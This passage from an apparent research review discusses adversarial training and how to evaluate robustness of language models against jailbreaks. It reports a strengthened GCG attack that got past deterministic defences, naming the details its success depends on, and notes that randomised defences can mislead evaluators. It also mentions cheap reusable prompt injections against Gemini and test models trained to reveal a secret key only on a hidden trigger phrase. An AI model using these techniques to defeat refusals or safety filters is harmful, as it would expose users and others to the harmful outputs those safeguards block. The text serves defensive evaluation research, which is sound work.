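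A collapse would be most likely in training on a model's embeddings, because the attack follows gradients there as it does with images. But researchers seldom use a single step there. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) describes PGD as the usual search method, and PGD is fast enough that researchers have little reason to use fewer steps. Xhonneux and colleagues' one-step experiment on a small Gemma model showed no collapse, but its conditions were mild. Until someone repeats it with a larger ε, longer training and regular many-step attacks on the embeddings, the absence of reported collapses is weak evidence that they can't happen.

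### A substitute for PGD

Wong and colleagues could detect a collapse by running five steps of PGD on one batch of images. Adversarial training on language models needs a similar test, and there are several candidates.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, built a stronger version of GCG with full access to the model and its defences. They tested it against four defences that involve no randomness, each on three open models. In 11 of the 12 combinations the model refused none of 50 harmful requests, and in the other it refused one.

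The attack's strength depended on details that would be easy to get wrong. The table shows its success rates, averaged over three runs, against Llama 3 8B with a filter that blocks improbable text.

| Version of the attack | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Full method, 500 steps | 99.3% |
| Full method, 100 steps | 88.0% |
| 100 steps, gradients used to choose tokens | 42.7% |
| 100 steps, fresh start for every request | 36.0% |
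| 100 steps, text split into tokens differently in search and test | 9.3% |
| 100 steps, search ignores the filter | 8.0% |

An evaluator who made either of the mistakes in the last two rows could have reported that the filter worked. Results for the version with gradients ranged from 4% to 82% between runs, so a single run would have been almost useless. Matching the tokens also required custom code for each model. PGD on images has pitfalls too, but it is much easier to run correctly.

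Randomised defences, which mask or replace some of the words in a prompt before the model or a safety detector reads it, were even harder to assess. Models with these defences refused between 62% and 88% of requests under Chen and colleagues' attack. The researchers don't believe those figures, because adding 20 tokens is enough to turn a harmful request into one that a detector should regard as safe. They think the randomness keeps the search from finding attacks that work, much as gradient masking does with images.

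Mathematical proof avoids this problem because it covers every attack within a stated limit. Chen and colleagues took a safety detector based on GPT-4o, averaged its verdict over many randomly altered copies of a prompt, and calculated that an attacker could change an average of 2.02 tokens without reversing the result. For a detector based on Llama 3 8B and an attacker who could change only a suffix, the average was 6.41 tokens. A standard GCG suffix has 20 tokens and a role-play prompt may have hundreds, so nearly all of the attacks people use fall outside the proofs.

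Embedding attacks are the closest to PGD in speed and method, but they search only near the prompts they start from. Schwinn and colleagues regard these attacks more as a development tool than as a realistic threat.

Even simple sanity checks from image research need rethinking for language models. If an attack on an image classifier fails with no limit on how much it can change the image, the attack must be broken, because an attacker who can replace the whole image can always change the label. Schwinn and colleagues point out that attackers on language models already have this freedom and still often fail without a lot of manual work, so a failure there doesn't prove that the attack is broken.

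They suggest building test cases with a known answer. A developer could train a model to withhold a secret key unless the prompt contains a hidden phrase. A successful prompt then certainly exists, and no judge is needed to recognise success. Researchers could measure how often an attack extracts the key, much as Wong and colleagues measured what PGD missed on small digit classifiers. The result would measure how well the attack searches, but not how well it would do against ordinary safety training.

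Monitoring a training run doesn't require a perfect attack. Five-step PGD is far from the strongest attack on images, but it exposed the failure because it was stronger than FGSM and different enough from it. A language model developer can do something comparable by regularly running an attacker that isn't used in training. A sudden gap between its success rate and the training attacker's would be a good reason to stop, but a small gap would be much harder to interpret, because both attackers may have missed the same prompts.

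### Cheaper defences and costlier attacks

Nasr and colleagues are the most prominent researchers to say that the lessons from images carry over to language models. But the image research, including Wong and colleagues' success with single-step training, supports the more careful lesson that a weak attack may be enough for training as long as it stays close to the worst case. Researchers need to use a stronger attack to confirm that it does.

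Rando and colleagues emphasize the differences more. They argue that problems with language models are harder to define, solve and evaluate, and that another decade of work may produce little real progress. Carlini and Tramèr worked on both papers, and Tramèr had described the degenerate minimum in 2017. The two positions are compatible, because researchers who failed to solve a simple, well-defined problem have little reason to expect easy success with a vague one.

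Rando and colleagues themselves give a reasonable reply, which is that small pixel changes were always a toy problem and language-model research may look harder only because it deals with real attackers. They still recommend returning to narrow, well-defined problems for scientific work, as do Schwinn and colleagues.

Schwinn and colleagues also expected that independent researchers, who had broken published defences for image models, would rarely do the same for language models because the attacks take so much time and computation. Nasr and colleagues broke 12 language model defences later the same year, but their team included people from three of the largest AI companies, so Schwinn and colleagues may still be right about other researchers.

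Other researchers and companies set aside worst-case robustness and try to make attacks rarer and harder to carry out. For example, in Howe and colleagues' spam experiments, an attacker who used a millionth of a model's pretraining computation on each email succeeded half the time. After adversarial training that used only about ten times that amount in total, and that the defender doesn't have to repeat for each email, the attacker succeeded less than 10% of the time with the same effort.

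Nasr and colleagues say that a defence offers no real security if a cluster of processors can break it in a day, though they accept that filters are useful against unskilled attackers. Rando and colleagues add that companies often combine many safeguards and keep the details secret, which prevents outsiders from testing them. They accept that newer models are generally harder to attack, but they think that the worst case has barely improved and that a rare successful attack matters more as models become more capable.

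Making attacks more expensive helps less when attackers can reuse what they find. In Howe and colleagues' tests, GCG had to work on each email separately, so the total cost grew with the number of emails. Shi and colleagues' attacks on Gemini searched for a single injection that worked across many conversations, for less than $10. Doubling that price would hardly matter to someone who could send the injection to thousands of people.
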